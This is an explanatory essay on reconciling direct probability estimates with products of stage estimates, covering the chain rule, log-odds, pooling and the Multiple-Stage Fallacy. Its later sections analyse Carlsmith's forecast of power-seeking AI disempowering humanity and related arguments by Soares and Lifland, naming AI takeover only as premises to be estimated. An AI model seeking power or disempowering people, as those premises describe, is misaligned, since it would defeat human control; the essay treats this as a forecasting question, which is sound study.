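# Reconciling Direct and Stage-by-Stage Probability Estimates That Disagree

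## When a direct estimate and a product of stages disagree

People commonly estimate the probability of a compound event, one that requires several things to happen, in two ways. A direct estimate, which some writers call a holistic or bottom-line judgment, is a single number for the whole event. A product estimate comes from breaking the event into stages, estimating the probability of each stage assuming all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying these stage estimates. People use both methods for events with no useful record of past frequencies, such as a war, an election result or a catastrophe from advanced AI, and the two answers often disagree.

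*On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) describes a weather forecaster who gives rain on day 1 a probability of 0.4, and rain on day 2 a probability of 0.8 if day 1 is wet. Together these imply a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for rain on both days, but the forecaster's direct estimate is 0.2.

### The arithmetic of the conflict

The forecaster's 0.8 is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has occurred. Mathematicians write it P(B|A), read it as "the probability of B given A", and define it as P(A and B) divided by P(A). If the 0.4 is right, about 40 out of 100 pairs of days like these begin with rain. The 0.8 applies only to those 40, and 80% of 40 is 32, so both days are wet in about 32 pairs. The direct estimate implies only 20.

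Rearranging the definition gives the chain rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

For a longer chain the pattern continues, with each new factor conditional on everything before it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The rule holds for any events, whether or not they influence one another. The usual mistake is to multiply by the second event's overall probability instead of its probability given the first. Suppose that a dry first day leaves only a 0.2 chance of rain on the second. The overall probability of rain on day 2 is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.44 treats the two days as unconnected and gives about 0.18. This is close to the forecaster's low figure of 0.2, so the forecaster may have ignored the link between the days.

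A set of probability judgments is coherent if it is consistent with the laws of probability. In the rain example, this means that a single assignment of probabilities to the four possible weather patterns (wet then wet, wet then dry, and so on) reproduces every number the forecaster gave. No assignment reproduces 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2 together, although any two of these numbers are compatible. The forecaster would therefore have looked coherent if nobody had asked about both days at once. Brown and Lindley (1978) remark in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)* that analysts quite often avoid the embarrassment of incoherence this way, by collecting no more judgments than the model needs.

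Coherent estimates can still be inaccurate. A forecaster who said 0.4, 0.8 and 0.32 would be coherent but might still be wrong about the weather. Experts can also give incoherent estimates. One of the 1978 paper's three coauthors estimated the probabilities of different causes of another's eventual death, giving 0.33 to heart failure, 0.27 to cancer, 0.23 to any other disease and 0.12 to unnatural causes. These cover every possibility, so they should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.95.

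### Log-odds

The size of a disagreement depends on the scale used to measure it. Estimates of 0.20 and 0.32 differ by 0.12, as do estimates of 0.50 and 0.62 or of 0.01 and 0.13. Yet moving from 0.01 to 0.13 is a far larger change of opinion than moving from 0.50 to 0.62.

Log-odds express this. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 in favour and a probability of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln[p/(1−p)], so probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 become 0, 1.39 and −1.39. On this scale, the forecaster's two figures for a wet pair of days are about 0.63 apart. The step from 0.50 to 0.62 is 0.49, and the step from 0.01 to 0.13 is 2.69.

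Lindley and colleagues prefer log-odds for two reasons. Log-odds run from minus infinity to plus infinity, which suits the normal distribution (the bell curve) that statisticians commonly use to describe errors, whereas probabilities stop at 0 and 1. They also think it more reasonable to assume that a person's errors have a constant spread in log-odds, because people judge probabilities near 0 or 1 more finely, in absolute terms, than probabilities near one half. The chain rule works only in probabilities, so anyone who wants a product estimate in log-odds has to multiply the probabilities first and then convert the result.

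### Which number should give way

Once the conflict is visible, there are many ways to remove it. Some of them, for the rain example, are these:

| Repair | Rain on day 1 | Rain on day 2, given rain on day 1 | Rain on both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the forecaster's numbers) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Change the direct estimate | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Change the conditional probability | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
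| Change the probability for day 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Change all three a little | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.27 |

Every repaired row is coherent, and the laws of probability give no reason to prefer one over another. Outside games of chance and random sampling, probability theory only "imposes constraints on the relations among" the probabilities of events (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*).

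The statistician Leonard Savage, who set out a theory of probability as personal opinion in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), complained of this gap in his own theory. In a passage that Lindley and colleagues quote, he observed that people feel relatively "sure" of some probabilities and "unsure" of others, and that when opinions clash "we sacrifice the unsure opinion to the sure ones". That seems to describe what people do. A forecaster with long records of what follows a wet day, for example, would keep the 0.8 and revise something else. But Savage found the terms "sure" and "unsure" vague, and neither his theory nor any other device he knew of made them more precise.

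Brown and Lindley report that decision analysts, who build formal models to help people choose, often keep the result of the more complex decomposition and disregard the simpler direct estimate. They admit to having once taught the subject that way in business schools, but they reject the rule. A decomposition can require judgments about unfamiliar hypothetical situations, while a direct estimate can rest on long experience with comparable whole cases, checked by hindsight. They accept that some judgments deserve more weight than others, but deny that the more elaborate calculation automatically deserves more weight or that the weaker judgment is worthless.

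Another common practice is to show people that their estimates are inconsistent and ask them to revise the numbers until they agree. Brown and Lindley don't object to this in principle, and the person may well notice a real mistake. But agreement is easy to produce, as the table shows, and the revised numbers aren't necessarily better.

### The surveyor's problem

Surveyors face the same problem. Their measurements of angles and distances contain errors, so the results usually conflict with plane geometry. Suppose a surveyor measures the three angles of a triangular field as 59, 61 and 63 degrees. These add up to 183, but the angles of a flat triangle add up to 180. If the three measurements are equally reliable, the natural correction is to subtract one degree from each. The conflict reveals an error that would have stayed hidden if the surveyor had measured only two angles and calculated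 the third by subtraction.

Lindley and colleagues propose treating probability judgments in this way, with the laws of probability in place of geometry. The direct estimate of 0.2 and the product estimate of 0.32 are like two bearings on one point. Statisticians measure the reliability of an estimate by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. Variance is the average squared distance of the error from its mean. If two estimates have independent errors of equal variance, their average has half that variance and twice the precision. Combining estimates of one probability into a single figure is called pooling, and in the rain example it gives a figure between 0.2 and 0.32.

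On this view, discarding an estimate because it conflicts with another is wasteful. Brown and Lindley describe work for the US Federal Energy Administration on forecasts of energy demand. Up to a dozen methods were available for a single quantity, and their results sometimes differed by a factor of three or more. Past practice was often to publish the estimate that seemed best and suppress the rest.

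The analogy with surveying has a few weaknesses. A surveyor can reduce error by measuring the same angle again, but a person who answers the same question twice remembers the earlier answer, so repetition does little to average out the error. The gain in precision also requires each estimate to contain valid information that the other lacks. Someone who bases the direct estimate and the stage estimates on the same few considerations has something closer to one measurement than two. It is also less clear what a probability judgment measures than what a surveyor measures. In one version of their method, Lindley and colleagues assume that the person has coherent underlying probabilities, which the process of stating them distorts. This assumption is convenient, but a reader may doubt that such probabilities exist before anyone asks for them.

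### Three causes of a gap

Pooling also assumes that both estimates measure the same quantity and that their errors scatter around the truth. Judgments can violate either assumption, and the right remedy depends on why the estimates disagree.

The two estimates may refer to different events. A forecaster who takes "rain on both days" to mean rain from morning to night on both days can say 0.2 without contradicting the other two judgments. Averaging 0.2 with 0.32 would then give an estimate for neither event, and the remedy is to restate the question. This mismatch is especially likely with a stage-by-stage calculation, because it counts only one path to the final event. If the direct estimate also covers ways the final event can happen without every stage occurring, the two figures should differ. Brown and Lindley report a related confusion in judgments of value. An official advising on nuclear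 waste equated one death with twenty cases of sterility when he was thinking of population growth, but his other answers implied that sterility was far worse, because there he was thinking of individual anguish. Once he considered both aspects throughout, he removed the inconsistency with little trouble.

Random error is another cause of disagreement. An hour later, the same forecaster, with the same information and understanding of the question, might have said 0.25 for two wet days. These errors can push an estimate up or down, so pooling the estimates reduces them, and it works best when the more reliable estimate gets more weight.

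Averaging does not remove systematic bias. Lindley and colleagues imagine a meteorologist whose forecasts of a 2/3 chance of rain are followed by rain only half the time. A listener who knows this record can read each 2/3 as 1/2, and should do so before combining the forecast with other estimates.

Any or all of these causes could produce the gap between 0.2 and 0.32. Identifying which ones did requires evidence beyond the two estimates, such as the forecaster's account of how they interpreted the question or a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

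### Known tendencies of each method

Direct estimates of compound events may tend to be too high. A combination of events can never be more probable than any one of its parts, but Tversky and Kahneman found that people often violate this "conjunction rule." They asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. A separate group, asked about seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place, gave a median of 4.7, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in the sixth place. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind, and words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily. Similarly, adding details to a story about the future can make it seem more plausible while making it less probable.

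Random noise may explain some of these violations without any bias. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) models probability judgment as recall from memory with random noise. In that model, the average estimate that two events both happen is never higher than the average estimate for either event alone, but noise can make an individual estimate higher. A single violation by one person is therefore weak evidence of a systematic tendency.

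A product of stages can also be too low, an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. In his example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, and multiplied to get about 2%. After Trump had cleared four, his chance of clearing the last two was 25% by the same reasoning but 74% on prediction markets. Yudkowsky thinks the error arises mainly because people do not revise their view of the world enough when they only imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded. He says they also overlook other routes to the outcome and avoid probabilities near 1, which lowers the product sharply in a long chain. Ten stages at 0.95 give 0.60, while ten at 0.85 give 0.20.

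There is less evidence for this tendency than its name implies, since one failed forecast shows little about multiplying stages in general. Yudkowsky cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival) as an egregious case. Kaufman replied that he had conditioned each stage on the earlier ones and had left out other routes to revival because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy.

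Both tendencies, where they exist, push the direct estimate above the product. The rain forecaster's direct estimate of 0.2 is already below the product of 0.32, so a correction that lowered the direct estimate and raised the product would widen the gap.

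## Checking that both numbers describe the same event

Multiplying stage estimates gives the probability that every stage occurs. A direct estimate usually gives the probability of the final event, however it comes about, so the two numbers can differ even when both are right.

Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy*, a page on a website about errors in reasoning, has an example from Joe Biden's presidency. Kamala Harris, then vice president, could have become the next president by succeeding Biden if he was removed from office, or by running and winning. A chain that starts with Biden's removal covers only the first possibility. Someone could coherently have given that chain 3% and given 30% to Harris becoming the next president by any means.

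The rain forecaster has no such excuse, because "rain on both days" means exactly that both stages occur.

### The other-routes identity

Write E for the final event and C for the completed chain, in which every stage occurs. E can happen with the chain complete or without it, and never both at once, so the two probabilities add up:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, split the risk from AI in this way, where C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Their second term includes futures in which people gradually and permanently lose control of their affairs without any such catastrophe. They point out that an analyst who omits this term assumes it is zero.

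Now suppose that the completed chain always brings about the event. Then P(E and C) is simply P(C), the product of the stage estimates, and the identity becomes:

P(event) = product + P(event by other routes)

The event's probability is at least the product of the stage probabilities, because any way for the event to happen without every stage can only add to it. A direct estimate below the product is therefore incoherent, though one above it may not be. The two have to be equal only if every stage is necessary for the event.

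The assumption that the completed chain always brings about the event also needs checking. If it does so only 80% of the time, a product of 5% contributes only 4 percentage points to the event's probability, and a direct estimate of 4% could be coherent with it. Adding the missing link as a final stage fixes this. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) includes such a stage in its estimate of the probability, by 2070, of an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The fifth stage is that AI systems permanently disempower almost all of humanity, and the sixth is that this amounts to an existential catastrophe.

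### How much the other routes have to contribute

Suppose that a person's stage estimates multiply to 5% and their direct estimate is 20%. Out of 1,000 imagined futures, the chain is complete in 50 and the event happens in 200. The other 150 cases must come from the 950 futures in which the chain fails, so the event needs a 15.8% chance in those futures:

P(E given not C) = (direct − product) / (1 − product) = 0.15 / 0.95 ≈ 0.158

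The same calculation for other direct estimates, with the product still at 5%, gives:

| Direct estimate | Chance of the event needed when the chain fails | Share of the event's probability from other routes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 7% | 2.1% | 29% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 50% |
| 20% | 15.8% | 75% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 90% |

Anyone with both numbers should estimate the chance in the middle column before adjusting anything, and preferably before calculating the value that would make the numbers agree. If the estimate is close to 16%, the 5% and 20% are consistent and need no adjustment. If it is 2%, the chain and the other routes together give 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 7%, so the disagreement is between 7% and 20%. Averaging 5% with 20% would mix estimates of two different events.

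It helps to consider separately each stage at which the chain can fail. Suppose the 5% comes from three stages with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The chain then fails at the first stage in 50% of futures, at the second in 30% and at the third in 15%. If the first stage is the invention of some technology, and the event cannot happen without it, the event has no chance in the 50% of futures that fail there. The missing 15 percentage points then have to come from the 45% that fail later, where the event would need a one-in-three chance. That is a high probability for futures in which the expected path to the event has failed, and someone who finds it implausible should look for another cause of the gap.

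People may well underestimate the probability of the other routes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches, using the example of a car that does not start. They varied the diagram and found that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, also describe how people do not move all of the missing probability to "all other" causes when researchers remove branches. Someone who has just written out one chain to a catastrophe may overlook other routes in a similar way, although the branches of a fault tree are alternatives, unlike the stages of a chain.

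Listing the other routes can produce the opposite error. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) holds that a hypothesis seems more probable when its description spells out its parts, and reports experiments that support this. Someone who lists eight vivid alternatives may therefore overestimate their combined probability. One precaution is to estimate that probability before and after listing them. If the two estimates differ greatly, neither deserves much confidence.

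### Other mismatches to rule out

The two numbers may also describe different events because their time limits differ. Carlsmith's chain stops at 2070, and he notes that later dates would raise his numbers. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (2022), posting as So8res, gives a probability for ruin "in our lifetimes", which for many readers extends beyond 2070. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The difference can be large. If the yearly risk from 2021 onwards were constant, a 20% chance by 2100 would be only about 13% by 2070. The deadline also has to apply to each stage. If the technology arrives in 2065, only five years remain for the later stages, so a person who estimates the chance that they "eventually" follow will give too high a probability.

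Definitions cause similar trouble. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. These can overlap, but a probability for one does not cover all three. Definitions can also differ on the cause. Carlsmith counts only catastrophes from AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions, and leaves out those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes another cause, many smaller harms from AI that compound over time into a catastrophe. A direct estimate for "existential catastrophe from AI" includes all of these, but a narrower question may not. If the question is about power-seeking AI, a catastrophe from misuse is a different event rather than another route to the same one.

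Even a careful reader can change the event's definition partway through. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares replaces Carlsmith's definition of a dangerous system with his own, and warns that this may explain some of their apparent disagreement.

The estimates should also rest on the same information. Carlsmith put the risk at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% in May 2022. Comparing the later total with the earlier stage estimates would show that he had changed his mind, not that his estimates were incoherent. The same problem can arise on a single day if a person allows for colleagues' opinions, or for how often detailed visions of the future turn out wrong, when judging the total but forgets both when judging each stage. Carlsmith had doubts of this kind because he expected detailed visions of the future to be wrong in general and knew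 that most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it. He tried to build these doubts into his stage estimates, though only "hazily". Two estimates based on different evidence may still be worth combining, but a gap between them does not show that either is mistaken.

Finally, the person may have judged each stage without assuming that the earlier ones had occurred. In that case the product is not the probability of the completed chain, and the other-routes identity does not apply to it. Suppose the world is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and each of three stages has a 0.9 chance in a favourable world and a 0.1 chance in an unfavourable one. Taken alone, each stage has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying gives 0.125. But if the first stage occurs, the world is probably favourable, so the second has a probability of 0.82. If both occur, the third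 has a probability of 0.89. The correct product is about 0.37, almost three times as high as 0.125.

Poor conditioning can also make the product of the stage estimates too high. Carlsmith thinks serious accidents with AI might lead to new laws, recalls or even bans. If they did, someone who judged the chance of an AI takeover without imagining the earlier accidents could overestimate it.

### Optional stages or poor conditioning?

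The dispute over Yudkowsky's Multiple-Stage Fallacy concerns two misuses of the chain rule: treating an optional stage as required, and judging later stages without properly conditioning on the earlier ones. Adding a term for the routes that skip the optional stage corrects the first error, but the second requires new stage estimates.

Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's nomination in 2016 seems to have had both problems. Silver's sixth hurdle was a fight at the party convention. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, notes that the fight never happened because Trump had already won enough delegates. But removing that hurdle would only have raised Silver's implied figure for the last two from 25% to 50%, well below the prediction markets. If the market price was about right, the rest of the gap seems to come from the fifth hurdle, where Silver's 50%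 did not reflect how strong a candidate Trump had to be to get that far.

Soares makes both criticisms of Carlsmith's chain. He argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will tend towards a total probability of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these, and Soares suspects that the number of stages produced it. Carlsmith's three-stage version also came to about 5%, but this is only weak evidence against the suspicion, because he deliberately kept his versions consistent with one another. A better test would be to give the two versions to separate groups of people.

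In a 2022 post, Soares argues that the risk is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough to cause ruin. On his view, humanity survives only if many things go right. For example, researchers must solve the technical problems in time, and the organisations that build AGI must be able to tell a real solution from a false one. Soares concedes that success at one of these tasks makes success at the others more likely, so survival is more probable than multiplying the separate chances would suggest. He also says that a good enough technical solution might make some of the other requirements unnecessary. A chain of conditions for survival can therefore also contain optional stages.

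This argument supports the importance of other routes less than the word "disjunctive" suggests. If a team runs out of time or mistakes a false solution for a real one, that is a way for Carlsmith's stages to come true, so it is a reason to raise the stage estimates rather than a separate route. Soares's own numbers fit this reading. In the earlier comments, his estimates for the three-stage version multiply to 77%, which leaves at most 23 percentage points for other routes, or about a quarter of the risk as he sees it. When Carlsmith asked which scenarios fell outside the chain, Soares mainly named the unintended release of systems that nobody found attractive to deploy, along with unspecified surprises.

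Adding up the probabilities of many ways to fail can inflate the total, because small overestimates accumulate. A writer who posts as TFD calls this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*. If 20 separate routes each have a true probability of 0.5% and a person gives each 1%, the total comes to 20% instead of 10%. Adding is also wrong when routes overlap, because it counts some futures twice. TFD acknowledges that the warning applies only if the person overestimates the parts, and rarely sees anyone do the addition explicitly.

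Aron T. (2023), in *Multiple stages of fallacy*, argues against treating the stages in Carlsmith's case as optional. Five true-or-false premises allow 32 combinations, and Aron T. thinks few of them make catastrophe at all likely, because a catastrophe of this kind would normally involve all five premises. The main exception is that people might lose control through large networks of AI systems that are each individually safe.

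In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argues that almost any story of an AI takeover includes enormous damage and the disempowerment of humanity, so those stages are close to necessary. Two of his other requirements are easier to avoid. Someone might build the systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, and people might mishandle the safety problem even if safe systems were not much harder to build than dangerous ones. He doubts that such exceptions account for close to half of the risk, and his report adds only a percentage point or two for them. If they account for less than half, a product of 5% implies a total below 10%. Someone who accepts that product and his view of the exceptions therefore cannot consistently give a direct estimate of 20%.

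That leaves poor conditioning, which Aron T. considers the larger error. Like Yudkowsky, Aron T. thinks people revise their views too little when they only imagine the early stages. Aron T. attributes this to general assumptions, such as how well institutions respond to danger, which affect many stages at once and are hard to change in imagination. Aron T. adds that when other people predicted the early stages and the estimator did not, their success is also evidence for their view of the later stages. This seems to be how conditioning should work, and the example of the favourable and unfavourable worlds shows how large the effect can be. It is less clear how often people fail to condition this way. Aron T. offers correlations between the answers of people who reviewed Carlsmith's report, but says these correlations deserve almost no trust. Even a reviewer who is pessimistic about every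 stage may have conditioned each one correctly. Aron T. also reports finding no good evidence that chains of this kind give low answers in practice.

Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) gives an example of careful conditioning. When he estimated the chance that cryonics would revive him, he gave a low probability to the obstacle that simulating his brain would cost too much, because a world that had cleared all the earlier obstacles would very likely have cheap and powerful computers. He left out some other routes, including physical revival without a simulation, which he put below 0.1%. He also defends multiplying stages more broadly, on the grounds that businesses do it successfully when they predict how many website visitors will become customers. This offers little reassurance about forecasts of unprecedented events, because a business can measure the rate at each step among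 the people who completed the previous one, and nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe.

None of this makes a direct estimate safer by default. Carlsmith replies to critics of long chains that shortening an argument, or forecasting only its conclusion, can hide how many things have to go right for the conclusion to be true. In the exchange with Soares, he gives the example of a person who wins the lottery and shortly afterwards gets hit by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone estimating this should break it into parts, because it requires several unlikely events. Soares agrees that some arguments have this structure. Carlsmith's reply is a good reason to keep the chain, and Tversky and Kahneman's experiments on the conjunction rule support it. But it does not show that he chose the right stages or conditioned them well enough. By his own standard, the stages should bring out whatever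 links them, so a factor that drives several stages, such as how competently governments respond, should be a separate premise.

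## Estimating the event and its opposite separately

The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, which allows another check on a chain of stages. A person estimates the event with one chain, estimates its non-occurrence with another, and adds the two results. The check has four steps:

1. Define the opposite as everything except the event, with the same deadline. The opposite of "a catastrophe by 2070" is "no catastrophe by 2070", which includes futures where the danger still lies ahead.
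2. Build a chain for the event, multiply its stage estimates, and add the probability that the event happens by other routes.
3. Put that work aside. Build a new chain of steps that would lead to the event not happening, multiply again, and add the other ways it could fail to happen.
4. Add the two totals.

The third step needs care because most events can fail to happen in many ways. For example, a chain that covers only the prevention of a disaster leaves out recovery from one. Sienicki and Sienicki include a separate term for recovery, the probability that people avoid every permanent outcome on their list even after a civilisation-scale catastrophe.

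The check is useful only if the two estimates could add up to something other than 1. A person who gives the event 5% and subtracts to get 95% for its opposite will get a sum of 1 even if the 5% is badly wrong. Adding up the chances of failure at each stage has the same problem if those chances come from the original stage estimates. In the earlier three-stage chain with a product of 5%, the chances of reaching each stage and failing there add up to 95%, because the total is always one minus the product.

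### What the sum suggests

If the sum is below 1, some futures are counted in neither total. One or both chains may have omitted routes, or the person may have given some stages too low a probability. Yudkowsky blames the Multiple-Stage Fallacy partly on the habit of avoiding probabilities near 1, which would lower both products. Someone who uses five stages in each chain and never goes above 0.8 for any stage gets at most 33% for each product, so the two sum to at most 66% before other routes are added.

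A sum above 1 suggests double counting or overstated stages. The person may have added routes that overlap, or counted the same future in both estimates, such as a disaster followed by recovery that is counted as both a catastrophe and a survival. Long, detailed lists of routes can also raise both totals.

The sum doesn't show which total is wrong, so the person has to look for futures that were left out or counted twice. Suppose the 5% above concerns a dangerous technology, and its first stage is a 50% chance that someone invents it. For the opposite, the person gives a 0.8 chance that developers find a way to make the technology safe, and a 0.75 chance that everyone who builds it then uses that method. Multiplying these gives 60%, so the two totals add up to only 65%. But the second chain covers only futures in which someone invents the technology. The opposite also includes the 50% of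 futures without it, so its total should be 50% plus 60% of the other 50%, or 80%. This correction reduces the shortfall from 35 percentage points to 15 without changing any of the person's stage estimates.

The two estimates can sum to 1 and both be wrong. Suppose the event's probability should be 20%, but an optimist gives the event 5% and its opposite 95%. The first estimate is 15 points too low and the second is 15 points too high, so they still sum to 1. Checking the sum can reveal errors that push both estimates in the same direction, but not general optimism or pessimism, which pushes them in opposite directions.

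### Three ways to repair the totals

Suppose now that the person has looked for omissions and double counting, and the totals are still 5% for the event and 60% for its opposite. There are at least three simple ways to distribute the missing 35 points:

| Repair | Calculation | Event | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal additions | Add 17.5 points to each total | 22.5% | 77.5% |
| Proportional scaling | Divide each total by 0.65 | 7.7% | 92.3% |
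| Averaging in log-odds | Average the log-odds of 5% and 40% | 15.8% | 84.2% |

The 40% in the last row is the event's probability according to the second estimate, since 100 − 60 = 40. All three answers lie between 5%, the result of accepting the first estimate unchanged, and 40%, the result of accepting the second. Lindley and colleagues mention this range as a possible restriction on any repair, but leave open whether further conditions could reduce it to a single answer. The repairs differ in how they measure the change in the numbers and in what they assume about the errors.

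Adding the same amount to both totals gives the same result as averaging 5% and 40%. This method assumes that both totals have errors of about the same size in percentage points, which is hard to believe when one total is close to zero. An error of 17.5 points is modest for an estimate of 60%, but it is three and a half times as large as an estimate of 5%.

Proportional scaling assumes that both totals are too low by the same fraction, so here each would be 65% of the true probability. Scaling keeps the opposite twelve times as probable as the event. This makes sense if the person omitted routes from both sides and the two lists are about equally incomplete. It makes less sense if the person understated the stages and one chain is longer, because the errors compound with each stage. If the event's chain has six stages, the opposite's has three, and every stage estimate is too low by the same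 factor, the event needs the larger correction and ends up at 11%.

Averaging in log-odds assumes that the two errors change the odds by about the same factor. The first estimate gives the event odds of 1 to 19 and the second gives it odds of 2 to 3, so the average multiplies the first odds by about 3.6 and divides the second by the same factor. Lindley and colleagues also give an approximate formula for adjusting probabilities in log-odds. It works well for small discrepancies, but applying it once to this pair would give 6.3%, so it is safer to calculate the average itself.

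Log-odds seem the most reasonable of the three scales when the errors in a small probability are random. But none of the repairs shows whether the errors are random, so someone who knows why the totals fall short should use that knowledge instead.

### Two statements about one event

The choice of repair matters much less when the two probabilities sum to nearly 1. Lindley and colleagues consider a person who gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.3. The log-odds of these figures are 0.41 and −0.85. Changing the sign of the second gives the log-odds it implies for the event, 0.85. The average of 0.41 and 0.85 is 0.63, which corresponds to a probability of 0.65. Adding 0.05 to each of the original probabilities also gives 0.65 for the event, and scaling them proportionally to sum to 1 gives 0.67.

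They treat the pair as two statements about the event, one made indirectly by estimating its opposite. Averaging them halves the variance if their errors are independent and equally variable, because their sum has twice the variance of either and halving the sum divides its variance by four. In their illustration, each statement has a standard deviation (the square root of its variance) of 0.2 in log-odds. A range of two standard deviations either way runs from 0.50 to 0.69 for the 0.6, but only from 0.59 to 0.71 for the reconciled 0.65.

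This gain depends on the errors in the two estimates being independent. If the person always chooses the second number to make the sum 1, averaging gains nothing because the second number adds no information. Between these extremes, the variance of the average is (1 + ρ)/2 times the original, where ρ is the correlation between the two errors after the second estimate is subtracted from 1 so that both refer to the event. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls by only 10%.

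Dividing the possibilities more finely doesn't restore the gain. If n exclusive possibilities cover every case and their estimates have independent errors, adding the same amount to each estimate so that they sum to 1 reduces the variance of each by a fraction 1/n. That is a half for an event and its opposite, but only a fifth for five possibilities.

Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 could not plausibly explain estimates of 5% for the event and 60% for its opposite. Those estimates imply probabilities of 5% and 40% for the event, which are about 2.5 apart in log-odds. Each estimate would need a standard deviation of about 1.8 for random errors to produce such a gap routinely. The range around the repaired figure of 15.8% would then run from about 1.5% to 70%. One gap is a poor guide to the size of a person's errors, but it is enough to show that 15.8% is not a precise estimate.

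Even a precise reconciliation only makes the person's own opinion consistent, and someone else may have reason to adopt a more extreme probability. In the example of 0.6 and 0.3, Lindley and colleagues imagine an investigator who starts at even odds and believes that the person's opinions usually favor the correct outcome. The investigator arrives at a probability of 0.77, because such a person is more likely to give these numbers when the event is going to happen.

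### Carlsmith's positive and negative versions

Carlsmith tried something similar in the appendix to his report on power-seeking AI. He worried that the number of premises, and their framing as steps towards doom, might have influenced his estimate. He therefore restated the argument with three premises instead of six, and wrote versions in which each premise describes a way for things to go well.

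His shorter negative version has these stages:

- By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how to gain power (65%).
- Building such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy (35%).
- Dangerous systems that people deploy disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

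These multiply to about 5%. The shorter positive version gives 35% to the systems not becoming feasible, 65% to safe systems not being much harder to build if they do, and 80% to humanity avoiding this kind of disempowerment if safe systems are much harder. Any one of these is enough to avoid the scenario, so the total comes from adding their contributions rather than multiplying the probabilities. The first contributes 35 percentage points, the second 65% of the remaining 65, or about 42, and the third 80% of the remaining 23, or about 18. The total is about 95%.

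Every figure in the positive version is one minus the matching figure in the negative version. The same is true of Carlsmith's six-premise positive version, whose figures (35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%) also give about 95%. Because he deliberately kept the versions consistent, comparing them could not have revealed a disagreement. The exercise therefore tested whether the new wording changed his mind, but it was not a full complement check. He thought it did little against bias, partly because he was used to thinking in the original six premises, though he found the cross-checking "at least somewhat helpful".

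The shorter version does contain one new judgment. Carlsmith gives its second stage 35% instead of the 40% in his main argument, because the shorter version doesn't assume strong incentives to build the systems. Without such incentives, he expects fewer dangerous systems to look attractive enough to deploy. He gives strong incentives an 80% chance, so the 35% implies a 15% probability for the second stage when those incentives are absent.

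The two versions are also slightly inconsistent. Any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, so the shorter version should be at least as probable as the longer one. But before rounding, his figures give 4.6% for the shorter version and 5.1% for the longer. The difference is too small to matter, because he estimates each stage only to the nearest five percentage points, but a larger one would have been worth investigating.

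His 95% is the probability of avoiding the scenarios in his chain. It is not quite the opposite of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI, because it also includes futures in which one happens some other way. Someone who raised the 5% to 7% to include those futures, but kept the 95%, would get a sum of 102%, because those futures would be counted in both figures.

### Lifland's objection to the framing

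Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, proposed a more substantial change. He thought that framing the problem as avoiding a catastrophe would bias people towards low estimates, and that they should also consider how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He compared this to strategy board games, where players often aim for a "win condition", a position from which they are confident of winning. For AI, such a position might combine an agreement among the major developers to slow down, limited AI systems that police the more dangerous ones, and much more safety research.

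Lifland's main reason is that many people and organisations could build dangerous systems. A chain of steps towards catastrophe leads readers to imagine one system, or one group of systems, taking over, but safety requires that no developer ever deploys a system that succeeds. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40%. Real developers copy and watch one another, so their chances aren't independent, but the example shows how small risks can add up. Lifland therefore thought that very high stage probabilities might be justified, although they feel overconfident. He said his concern was similar to Soares's argument that the risk is disjunctive.

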